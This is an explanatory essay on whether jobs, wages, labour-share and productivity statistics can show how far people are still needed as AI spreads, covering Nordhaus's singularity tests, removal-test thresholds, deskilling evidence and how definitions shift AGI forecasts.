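Governments publish most of the figures in the last column. The figures in the middle column are harder to estimate, and a ruler who expected resistance would have good reason to keep the second one secret. Strikes and shutdowns give some evidence about the third, although managers usually keep the most essential staff at work. A more deliberate test would be to run one service without its staff for a month, with officials ready to step in, and record each time they had to.

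## Do economic statistics show how much human work is still needed?

Governments regularly publish figures on jobs, pay, output and investment. If people were becoming unnecessary on a large scale, some of these figures would eventually change sharply. In the United States, the only figure to have reached a record high or low is workers' share of income, which began falling long before modern AI.

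### What each statistic should do

| Statistic | As people become less necessary | What else could move it |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Falls, unless people accept lower pay | Recessions, interest rates, immigration, ageing |
| Wages | May rise while AI helps workers, then level off or fall | Inflation, labour shortages, minimum wage laws |
| Labour share | Falls towards zero if AI can do everything | Weak competition, foreign trade, rising housing costs |
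| Productivity (output per hour worked) | Grows faster and faster | Booms and slumps, older technologies |
| Investment | Shifts towards computers, robots and power | Cheap credit, speculation, chip prices |

Productivity has the simplest connection to the need for people, because it is output divided by hours of human work. In an example from the economist William Nordhaus, an aircraft's output per pilot doubles when the number of pilots falls from two to one, and becomes infinite when it falls from one to none.

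### The latest figures

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, yet unemployment fell to 4.03%, its lowest since January 2025. In *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, Berger (2026) explains that the supply of workers is growing slowly. The labour force grew by 337,000 over the past year, down from more than a million the year before, so it takes few new jobs to keep unemployment steady. Anyone who looked only at job creation might blame AI for a slowdown that has another cause.

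*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report that counts 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than pre-pandemic growth would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall comes mostly from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. The report's researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed.

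The clearest sign of AI's influence is among young workers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) uses payroll records from 25,000 US firms. Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has shrunk by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Across all ages, employment has grown by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% a year in the least exposed. The overall difference is small partly because the youngest group made up only 7.4% of the workers.

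According to the lab, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern by age in Denmark, but changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged its staff to use AI. If AI were the main cause of the pattern, we would expect some relationship.

Employers report little change from AI. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. Employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. The survey came out in February, so the answers don't reflect models released since then.

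Early figures show US productivity growing at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026 (Newsroom America, 2026), but an annual rate exaggerates the effect of one unusual quarter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) puts growth over the whole year at 2.1%, which is close to the average since 1947.

The labour share is more unusual. Workers received 52.8% of business output in the second quarter, the lowest figure in Bureau of Labor Statistics records, which begin in 1947. A broader measure, the share of national income spent on employees' pay and benefits, was 49.6% in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of national income.

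Much of this decline cannot be due to modern AI. Crosby (2026) notes in *A new low for American workers* that the business measure was 63.9% in early 2000. Corporate profits also rose 9% between the first and second quarters of 2026. AI may have contributed to the rise, but so may anything else that lets firms charge more or pay less.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed a way to read several of these statistics together. By an economic singularity, Nordhaus means a point after which improvements in computing and AI make economic growth accelerate rapidly. The reasoning begins with a standard formula:

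growth in output = growth in overall efficiency + α × growth in capital + (1 − α) × growth in labour

Here α is capital's share of income, and capital includes computers and software. If capital grows by 10% a year while efficiency and the workforce stay the same, output grows by 4% a year when α is 40% and by 8% when α is 80%.

Whether α rises depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. If it is above one, cheaper and better machines take a growing share of income, so the limited number of workers holds growth back less and less. If it is below one, labour becomes the bottleneck. In one of Nordhaus's simulations, the elasticity is 1.25, machines improve by 10% a year and the number of workers stays constant. Growth looks fairly ordinary for about 70 years, then accelerates sharply.

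Nordhaus derived six tests from this reasoning and applied them to US data up to the mid-2010s:

| Test | Reason for it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Can capital readily replace labour? | Growth can outrun the workforce only if the elasticity is above one | Unclear: about one |
| Is productivity growth rising? | This is the main effect of a singularity | No: it peaked in the 1950s |
| Is capital's share of income rising? | Income should move from workers to the owners of machines | Yes: by about half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
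| Is capital growing ever faster relative to output? | Machines should multiply faster than the goods they make | No: the ratio had been falling slowly |
| Is information technology a rising share of capital? | Computers and software should come to dominate investment | Yes, but slowly |
| Are official figures missing rapid growth? | Hidden improvements in computing should raise productivity in the industries that use it | No: there was no broad acceleration |

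In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share reaches 80%. Nordhaus calculated that this would happen around 2100 if the trend since 2000 continued, and concluded that a singularity was not near.

The newer figures lead to almost the same estimate. Between early 2000 and the second quarter of 2026, the labour share of business output fell by about 0.42 percentage points a year. At that rate, capital's share would reach 80% around 2104. But Crosby's figures also show a fall of 0.9 points in a single quarter of 2026, and at that pace capital's share would reach 80% in about nine years. One quarter is a poor basis for a forecast, but a 26-year average is not much better if AI has recently changed the trend.

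Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates three of the tests every month: productivity growth, capital's share and information technology's share. The lab dropped the tests of substitution and hidden growth because they are hard to measure regularly. It also dropped the ratio of capital to output because the ratio could rise if companies accumulate machines before the machines produce much, or fall if each machine later produces far more.

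The lab added other series, such as interest rates and electricity generation, for a total of 12 indicators. In July 2026 it found strong evidence of transformation in two of them, capital's share of income and the share of business assets that consists of software and research. It found mild evidence in four and none in six, including output growth and both measures of productivity growth. Overall, the lab saw "no decisive evidence".

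An indicator can count as "strong evidence" just by continuing a rise that began long before modern AI, as capital's share has done. This is because the lab estimates how much each indicator would normally vary if its trend had stopped in 2010, and calls the evidence strong if the recent value is in the top 5% of that range.

One of the added indicators comes close to measuring whether machines could make more machines without people. It is the share of spending on a product that goes to capital instead of labour, added up across the whole supply chain. For example, a firm that sells a computer for $1,000 might pay $600 for chips and $100 in wages, and keep $300 for its owners. Capital would get 75% of the $400 not spent on chips. But if the chip maker paid $360 of its $600 in wages and kept the rest for its owners, capital would get only 54% of the full $1,000. The share would reach 100%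 only if nobody in the supply chain earned a wage. For US electronics, this share has been flat or falling slightly.

### Why the figures can look normal

New AI abilities do not affect the economy until people use them. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* reports that about 70% of firms in the four-country survey had adopted AI, but Yotzov and colleagues found that executives used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and also found that adoption was widespread but limited, with most firms buying subscriptions and little new equipment.

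The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that 5.7% of US working hours involved generative AI in mid-2025. If AI made those hours a quarter more productive, the economy's productivity would rise by about 1.4%. Spread over three years, that gain would be hard to distinguish from the usual variation in productivity growth. The share is probably higher now, but it would have to grow several-fold to make the effect obvious.

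Workers also move to new tasks. In the nineteenth century, employers prized "lightning calculators", people who could add several columns of figures at once. Calculating machines made the skill worthless, but national employment did not collapse, because people found other work. As Nordhaus points out, by the time AI has mastered today's tasks, there may be new ones. Moving to new tasks would no longer keep people employed if AI learned those tasks faster than people could invent them.

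Falling prices can hide a very large change. If lawyers write 10 million contracts a year at $1,000 each, their clients spend $10 billion. If AI then writes 30 million a year at $20 each, spending falls to $600 million even though there are three times as many contracts. Good statistics would count the extra contracts as growth, but further improvements would then barely affect total output because clients would be spending so little on contracts. The economy could depend on AI for every contract while AI's share of national income stayed tiny.

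Farming shows how little an industry's income can reflect people's need for it. Farms produce a little under 1% of US output and employ fewer than 2% of workers, but the country would starve without food from its own farms or foreign ones. Farming's share of output is small because food is abundant and people can eat only so much. A family that spends 40% of its income on food will spend only 6% if food prices fall by 90% and it eats 50% more.

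A low labour share of national income would not prove that people had become unnecessary. The price of food measures what a little more or less of it is worth, not what people would pay to avoid starving, and wages measure the value of labour in the same way. Workers could receive 1% of national income for work that nobody could live without, as long as plenty of people were available to do it. If those workers became scarce, their pay would rise sharply, as food prices do in a famine.

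### Measures of how much people use AI

Some researchers have begun to collect figures on AI itself. The website *Tracking AI Influence* gathers measures of AI's role in the economy, culture and society because its creators worry about gradual disempowerment. The Anthropic Economic Index records how people in different occupations use Claude. It distinguishes automation, in which the user hands over a whole task, from augmentation, in which the user and the AI work on it together.

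The distinction between automation and augmentation seems useful. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that employment of young workers had fallen or grown more slowly in occupations where a high share of AI use was automation. It found no clear relationship between augmentation and their employment. But the index covers only Claude, which, according to The Economist, people use mainly for writing computer code.

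Indices of AI use also don't measure how much people depend on it. Doctors at a hospital might ask an AI thousands of questions a day that they could answer from a textbook, while the hospital's pharmacy relies on one AI system to run a machine that nobody can operate by hand. A count of queries would make the doctors look far more dependent than the pharmacy. Comparing how much each department's work suffered during an outage would be a better guide, though it would still measure only how much the hospital needs AI, rather than how much it needs people.

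The share of firms using AI can also stop rising while firms grow more dependent on it. The lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that, on net, only 4% of firms expect to go from using no AI to using some in the next three years. Firms that already use AI could hand over much more of their work to it without changing that figure.

### What the statistics can rule out

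The statistics do show that the US economy still needs a lot of human work. About 81% of Americans of prime working age have jobs, and employers pay workers roughly $15 trillion a year. Competing firms would not keep spending that much for long if they knew how to replace most of their staff cheaply.

The figures also show that machines have not taken over production as a whole. In a review of economic models, Trammell and Korinek (2023) found that such a takeover should bring much faster growth as well as a lower labour share. The labour share has fallen, but growth has not risen sharply.

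AI might already be able to run some sectors badly on its own without the statistics showing it, because they record what employers do, not what would happen if people left. Employers would have no reason to dismiss everyone when AI reached what Cotra calls adequacy, and perhaps not at parity either. Jobs and wages might not change much until AI was close to supremacy.

Publication adds more delay. The income figures for July to September came out in early December. At METR's estimated rate, the time horizons of leading models would have more than doubled in the five months after the start of July.

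Interest rates could give an earlier warning because they reflect expectations. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so lenders should demand higher returns. The lab rated real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates as neutral in its June update and as mild evidence of transformation in July. But heavy government borrowing can also raise real rates.

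## Where should the line be drawn?

Even with perfect statistics, somebody would have to decide how small people's contribution must be before it counts as negligible. On Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra sets the threshold for full automation of AI research at a 25% slowdown without the leading company's technical staff, a figure she calls "pretty arbitrary".

### How the threshold moves the date

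Suppose removing the staff would slow research by 50% today, and this loss halves at regular intervals. The time until the loss is "negligible" then depends heavily on the threshold.

| Loss below which people count as negligible | Wait if the loss halves every year | Wait if it halves every three years |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4 months | 1 year |
| 25% | 1 year | 3 years |
| 10% | 2.3 years | 7 years |
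| 1% | 5.6 years | 17 years |

Tightening the threshold from 25% to 10% more than doubles the wait. This fits Cotra's remark that when a milestone seems only a few years away, changing its definition can easily double or triple the forecast wait. The threshold would matter much less if the output lost by removing people fell suddenly. For example, if people did one indispensable job until AI learned it, removing them might reduce output by 100% one month and by almost nothing the next.

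Some milestones, such as Cotra's adequacy, parity and supremacy, don't require choosing a percentage. Each marks the point where one quantity rises above zero or overtakes another. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses a similar comparison. Its "superhuman AI researcher" arrives roughly when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. These milestones are less arbitrary than a percentage, but people could still add a great deal after a superhuman AI researcher arrived.

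### The puzzle of the heap

Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap. Yet if someone keeps taking grains, eventually only one is left, and one grain is not a heap. The ancient Greek puzzle is to say which grain made the difference.

Some philosophers think there is an exact loss of output below which people are unnecessary, though we can never discover it. Others think the word "unnecessary" has no exact boundary. Either way, nobody will be able to name the day people became unnecessary. But we can judge clear cases. A tax office that would lose 90% of its output without staff needs them, and one that would lose a thousandth of 1% does not. We can also tell whether the loss is shrinking, and we can agree on a line for practical purposes, just as police can enforce a speed limit of 70 miles an hour even though driving does not suddenly become dangerous at that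 speed.

An agreed line is most useful when people hand over work in small steps. In an interview with RAND, Benjamin Boudreaux warns that each decision to delegate something to AI may make sense on its own, but millions of them together leave no human really deciding anything. A line gives people a reason to stop and check, even if the step that crosses it is no worse than the one before. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) also expects people to gradually lose the ability to change course, but still finds it useful to speak of a point of no return.

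In many disputes about AI, people also use the same words for different things. Early in 2026, Cotra disputed a claim that Claude Opus 4.5 already met OpenAI's definition of AGI, which Planned Obsolescence quotes as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" could refer to tasks, hours or wages, and agreeing on a percentage would not settle which. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) considers a stricter type of definition, based on psychological tests, that requires AI to match a well-educated adult across the full range of mental abilities. AI systems from 2025 failed it because they were far behind on some of those abilities.

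### Nine functions out of ten

Suppose a society depends on ten functions. Nine would run perfectly without people, but the water supply would stop.

| Rule for combining the functions | Score |
|---|---|
| Simple average | 90% |
| Average weighted by spending, with water at 1% | 99% |
| Weakest function | 0% |

A society that needs all ten would stop functioning, so only the last score reflects the danger. Weighting by spending makes the score more misleading here because water is cheap and so gets little weight.

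The same choice affects scores for AI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) tests ten mental abilities and gives each a weight of 10%. Reynolds (2025) objects in *From Checklists to Clusters* that a system could score 90% for speed and zero for storing long-term memories, and still earn nine points out of 100 for its speed. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, recalculated the published scores with a formula that can be more or less forgiving of weaknesses:

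score = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores for the n abilities. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more, and the result approaches the lowest score.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's average over all values of p from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

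GPT-5's 16% is an artefact. The model scored zero for storing long-term memories, which would make its geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced zeros with a millionth. Using a billionth would have halved the result to 8%.

Fourati also argues against using only the lowest score, because it changes only when the weakest ability improves. By that measure, GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4. If GPT-5's memory score rose from zero to 30%, its ordinary average would rise by only three points, while its geometric mean would jump to about 55%.

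The choice of rule need not be a matter of taste, because the right value of p for a society depends on how well one function can stand in for another. A country whose farms fail can import food as long as others will sell it, but extra accountancy cannot make up for a lack of water. Economists use the same formula to describe how inputs combine, with an elasticity of substitution equal to 1/(1 − p). Jones and Tonetti's preferred elasticity of 0.3 corresponds to a p of about −2.3, which is stricter than any value in Fourati's range.

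A weak function may also slow the others without stopping them. A forum comment, *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, gives the example of research in which AI speeds up everything except 1% of the work. The research as a whole can then go at most 100 times faster, however fast the other 99% becomes.

It is better to publish separate scores alongside any single score, because a single score doesn't show where a system is weak. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends reporting a profile of scores across ten mental faculties. It distinguishes a system that beats the median person on all ten from one that reaches the 99th percentile on all ten. Few individuals would meet even the lower standard, but a society can still rely on people for all ten faculties because different people are good at different things.

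### How long people are away

The result of a removal test depends partly on how long people stay away, as these invented figures illustrate.

| Function | Output after a week | After a year | After ten years | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water supply | 100% | 0% | 0% | Treatment chemicals run out |
| Tax office | 40% | 90% | 100% | AI learns to handle unusual cases |
| Roads | 100% | 95% | 40% | Surfaces wear out faster than robots mend them |
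| Average | 80% | 62% | 47% | |

After a week, the tax office seems to need people most, but after a year the water supply does. Even the ten-year figure can be misleading, because if AI restored the water supply in the second year, the table would show 100% after ten years, although the population could not have survived the gap. A test should therefore report the lowest level output reached and how long it stayed there. The gap would matter less in AI research, where a year without progress would only delay results.

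The right length of time depends on the decision. A government preparing for a strike needs to know what would happen over several weeks, while a company that plans to dismiss its last engineers needs to know about the whole life of its machines.

### Contributions that are easy to miss

Cotra's test removes only the technical staff. The executives who set the company's goals and the customers who pay for its models would carry on as before. A test can also leave out maintenance. An outside engineer who services the cooling system twice a year is not on the company's payroll, but the computers would eventually overheat without that servicing.

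Training data raises a different problem because people have already supplied most of it. Removing today's lawyers would not erase the judgments and contracts from which an AI learned the law. A removal test measures only what people would have added later, such as the first interpretations of a new statute.

That continuing contribution may be larger than it looks. In a model by Acemoglu and colleagues (2026), people's effort to learn also adds to a shared stock of general knowledge. Accurate advice from AI agents improves their decisions now but gives them less reason to learn. If the advice is accurate enough and people readily cut back their effort, general knowledge eventually disappears. Moderately accurate AI can therefore be better for people than very accurate AI, according to a summary from MIT. This result depends on human effort being necessary to maintain the knowledge, so it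 would weaken if AI could do the research and share its findings. A removal test lasting a month would not detect the effect.

People also create demand. If everyone vanished, a fully automated bakery could keep making bread, but nobody would eat it. A test of whether the bakery needs workers should remove people as workers but keep them as customers. Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI removes them as both. That suits the question of whether AI could outlast humanity, but it is little help in judging whether people could all retire.

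Setting goals is harder to classify. A couple who commission a house do none of the building, but without them the builders would not know whether to build a house or a shop. Choosing a goal sometimes takes very little work. Andon Labs only had to tell its shopkeeping agent to make a profit. In research, choosing a good question may be the hardest part of the job, and people chose the question in both studies in which AI agents worked alone.

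Choosing goals counts as work when it takes skill that AI lacks. When people are simply saying what they want, it is better to treat their choice as the standard for judging the work. A test could separately report the loss if people stopped working but kept choosing goals and the loss if they stopped both. The first figure could fall to zero in a society that people still controlled. The second is hard to interpret because nobody would be saying whether the output was what people wanted.

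### People in reserve

People who add nothing on an ordinary day may be vital when something fails. Suppose AI runs a power grid perfectly except for one breakdown every 20 years. Engineers could restore power in a day, while AI alone would take 60 days. The engineers therefore save 59 days of electricity, or 0.8% of the 20-year total. Under a 1% threshold, their contribution would count as negligible, even though a two-month blackout could kill many people.

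The engineers are useful only if they still know what to do. In 2009, Air France flight 447 stalled and crashed into the Atlantic after a faulty airspeed reading made its automatic system hand control to the crew. According to *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, the accident report listed a lack of training in manual flying at high altitude as a contributing cause. International guidelines now recommend that pilots regularly practise manual flying. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (2026) proposes that surgeons also maintain their ability to work without AI and be tested on it periodically.

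Mental skills may be harder to keep in reserve than physical ones. *I think, therefore I hit*, a study of performance in complex tasks, notes that without practice, people usually retain physical skills for years but lose mental skills much faster.

Evidence that AI itself causes people to lose skills is mixed. Sánchez (2026) reviews the medical research in *Augmentation or erosion?* The most worrying result comes from a Polish study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. After clinics began using AI routinely, doctors found an adenoma in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI, down from 28.4% before. But the study only compared two periods, so something other than AI use may have changed between them.

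A Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The figures show how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
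| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The apparent lasting gain for inexperienced doctors almost vanished once the researchers adjusted for differences between individual doctors. The trial also cannot rule out a substantial loss of skill. The uncertainty range for experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final period. The doctors used AI for months, whereas a society might rely on it for decades.

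AI may do more harm by preventing people from learning a skill in the first place. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), researchers gave some participants an AI assistant for fraction problems and then removed it without warning. Those participants gave up more readily and did worse than people who had practised alone. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz. In another experiment, with 211 people, access to AI instead raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, mostly among people who asked it to explain ideas.

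These effects may not last. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes that such experiments do not establish durable skill loss. In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) model how a lasting loss could occur. People in the model learn by practising, forget when they stop, and need some existing ability in order to learn. Past a critical threshold, the loss becomes irreversible. This result depends on the assumption about existing ability, because a society with good textbooks or AI tutors might be able to start again from nothing.

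Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, and maintain the expertise and institutions it would need. A tax office could switch off its AI without warning for one day each year and record how many cases its staff settled correctly. The test should include people hired after the AI was introduced, because longer-serving staff may be relying on skills that new staff aren't learning.

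### How definitions change forecasts

The wording of a question can greatly change AI researchers' forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Some were asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both questions excluded jobs where being human is itself an advantage, and both were about what would be feasible rather than what employers would adopt. The combined forecasts gave an even chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

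An occupation is made up of tasks, so the dates for automating all tasks and all occupations should be close. Grace and colleagues do not know why they differ by 69 years. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about specific jobs, such as surgeon, which may have made full automation seem harder. Some respondents may also have answered about adoption despite the instructions. The gap also appeared in a 2016 survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), in which researchers put the automation of all occupations 122 years away, far later than that of all tasks.

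Even the date for tasks depended on how the question was asked. Researchers who named the year by which they saw a 50% chance put it 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years.

Other surveys have used looser definitions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) asked about machines that could beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. The 2026 forecasts use several more:

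| Source | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals at 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | Experts: 2050; superforecasters: 2047 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI is better than top experts at virtually all tasks, and can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

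The forecasts probably differ mainly because the two groups disagree about how fast AI will improve. Lifland and colleagues also had METR's November report on the acceleration at Anthropic, which they call their most important evidence. Definitions cannot explain most of the difference, because the last milestone demands better performance than the first, yet its forecast is about 20 years earlier. The dates in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) do assume that a majority of the panel will agree that the milestone has been reached before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance.

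Forecasters who share a definition can see where they really disagree. Lifland and colleagues think a superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027. Mowshowitz uses their definition and puts the chance at somewhat under 50%.

Keeping a definition fixed, even an arbitrary one, also lets readers see when forecasters change their minds. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define an "automated coder" as AI good enough that the leading company would rather dismiss its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. According to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland had moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

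### One threshold, a range or several lines

A single threshold such as 25% makes progress easy to track, but people may read too much into the day AI crosses it. A range better reflects how vague the boundary is. Researchers could say that people are clearly needed if removing them would reduce output by more than 30%, clearly not needed if it would reduce output by less than 1%, and borderline in between. But the ends of the range are also arbitrary, and an employer whose staff fall in the borderline zone still has to decide whether to keep them.

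Separate lines for separate decisions avoid much of this trouble, because the consequences of each decision help to determine where its line belongs.

| Decision | What to measure | Where to draw the line |
|---|---|---|
| Should a firm keep a team? | Output lost without the team | Where the loss equals the team's cost |
| How many grid engineers should a regulator require? | Time they would need to restore power without AI | The longest blackout the public could safely endure |
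| When should a government prepare for a fall in wages? | Cost of replacing workers with AI | Early enough to change taxes and benefits first |
| When may a state hand a decision to AI? | Whether people could take the decision back | Before it loses the people who know how |

A firm can calculate where to draw the line. If a team costs $2 million a year and the firm's output is worth $100 million, the team pays for itself as long as removing it would cut output by more than 2%. A regulator may need a stricter line for the same team, because the firm's calculation leaves out harm to everyone else.

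Several researchers who study these risks favour drawing more than one line. Mowshowitz lists separate dates for AI taking over AI research, for the point of no return and for human extinction, and sees good reasons to care about each. Cotra, in a debate with Lee, calls self-sufficient AI a late milestone and expects weaker ones, such as how many people AI still needs, to matter more for policy. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that minimum levels of human participation should differ between areas such as democratic government, the armed forces and critical infrastructure, depending partly on how easily people could reverse a mistake.

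Some lines deserve much more caution than others because mistakes about them are harder to reverse. A firm that dismisses its translators too soon can hire others while translators still exist. If every firm does the same and nobody trains new translators, there may be no one left to hire.
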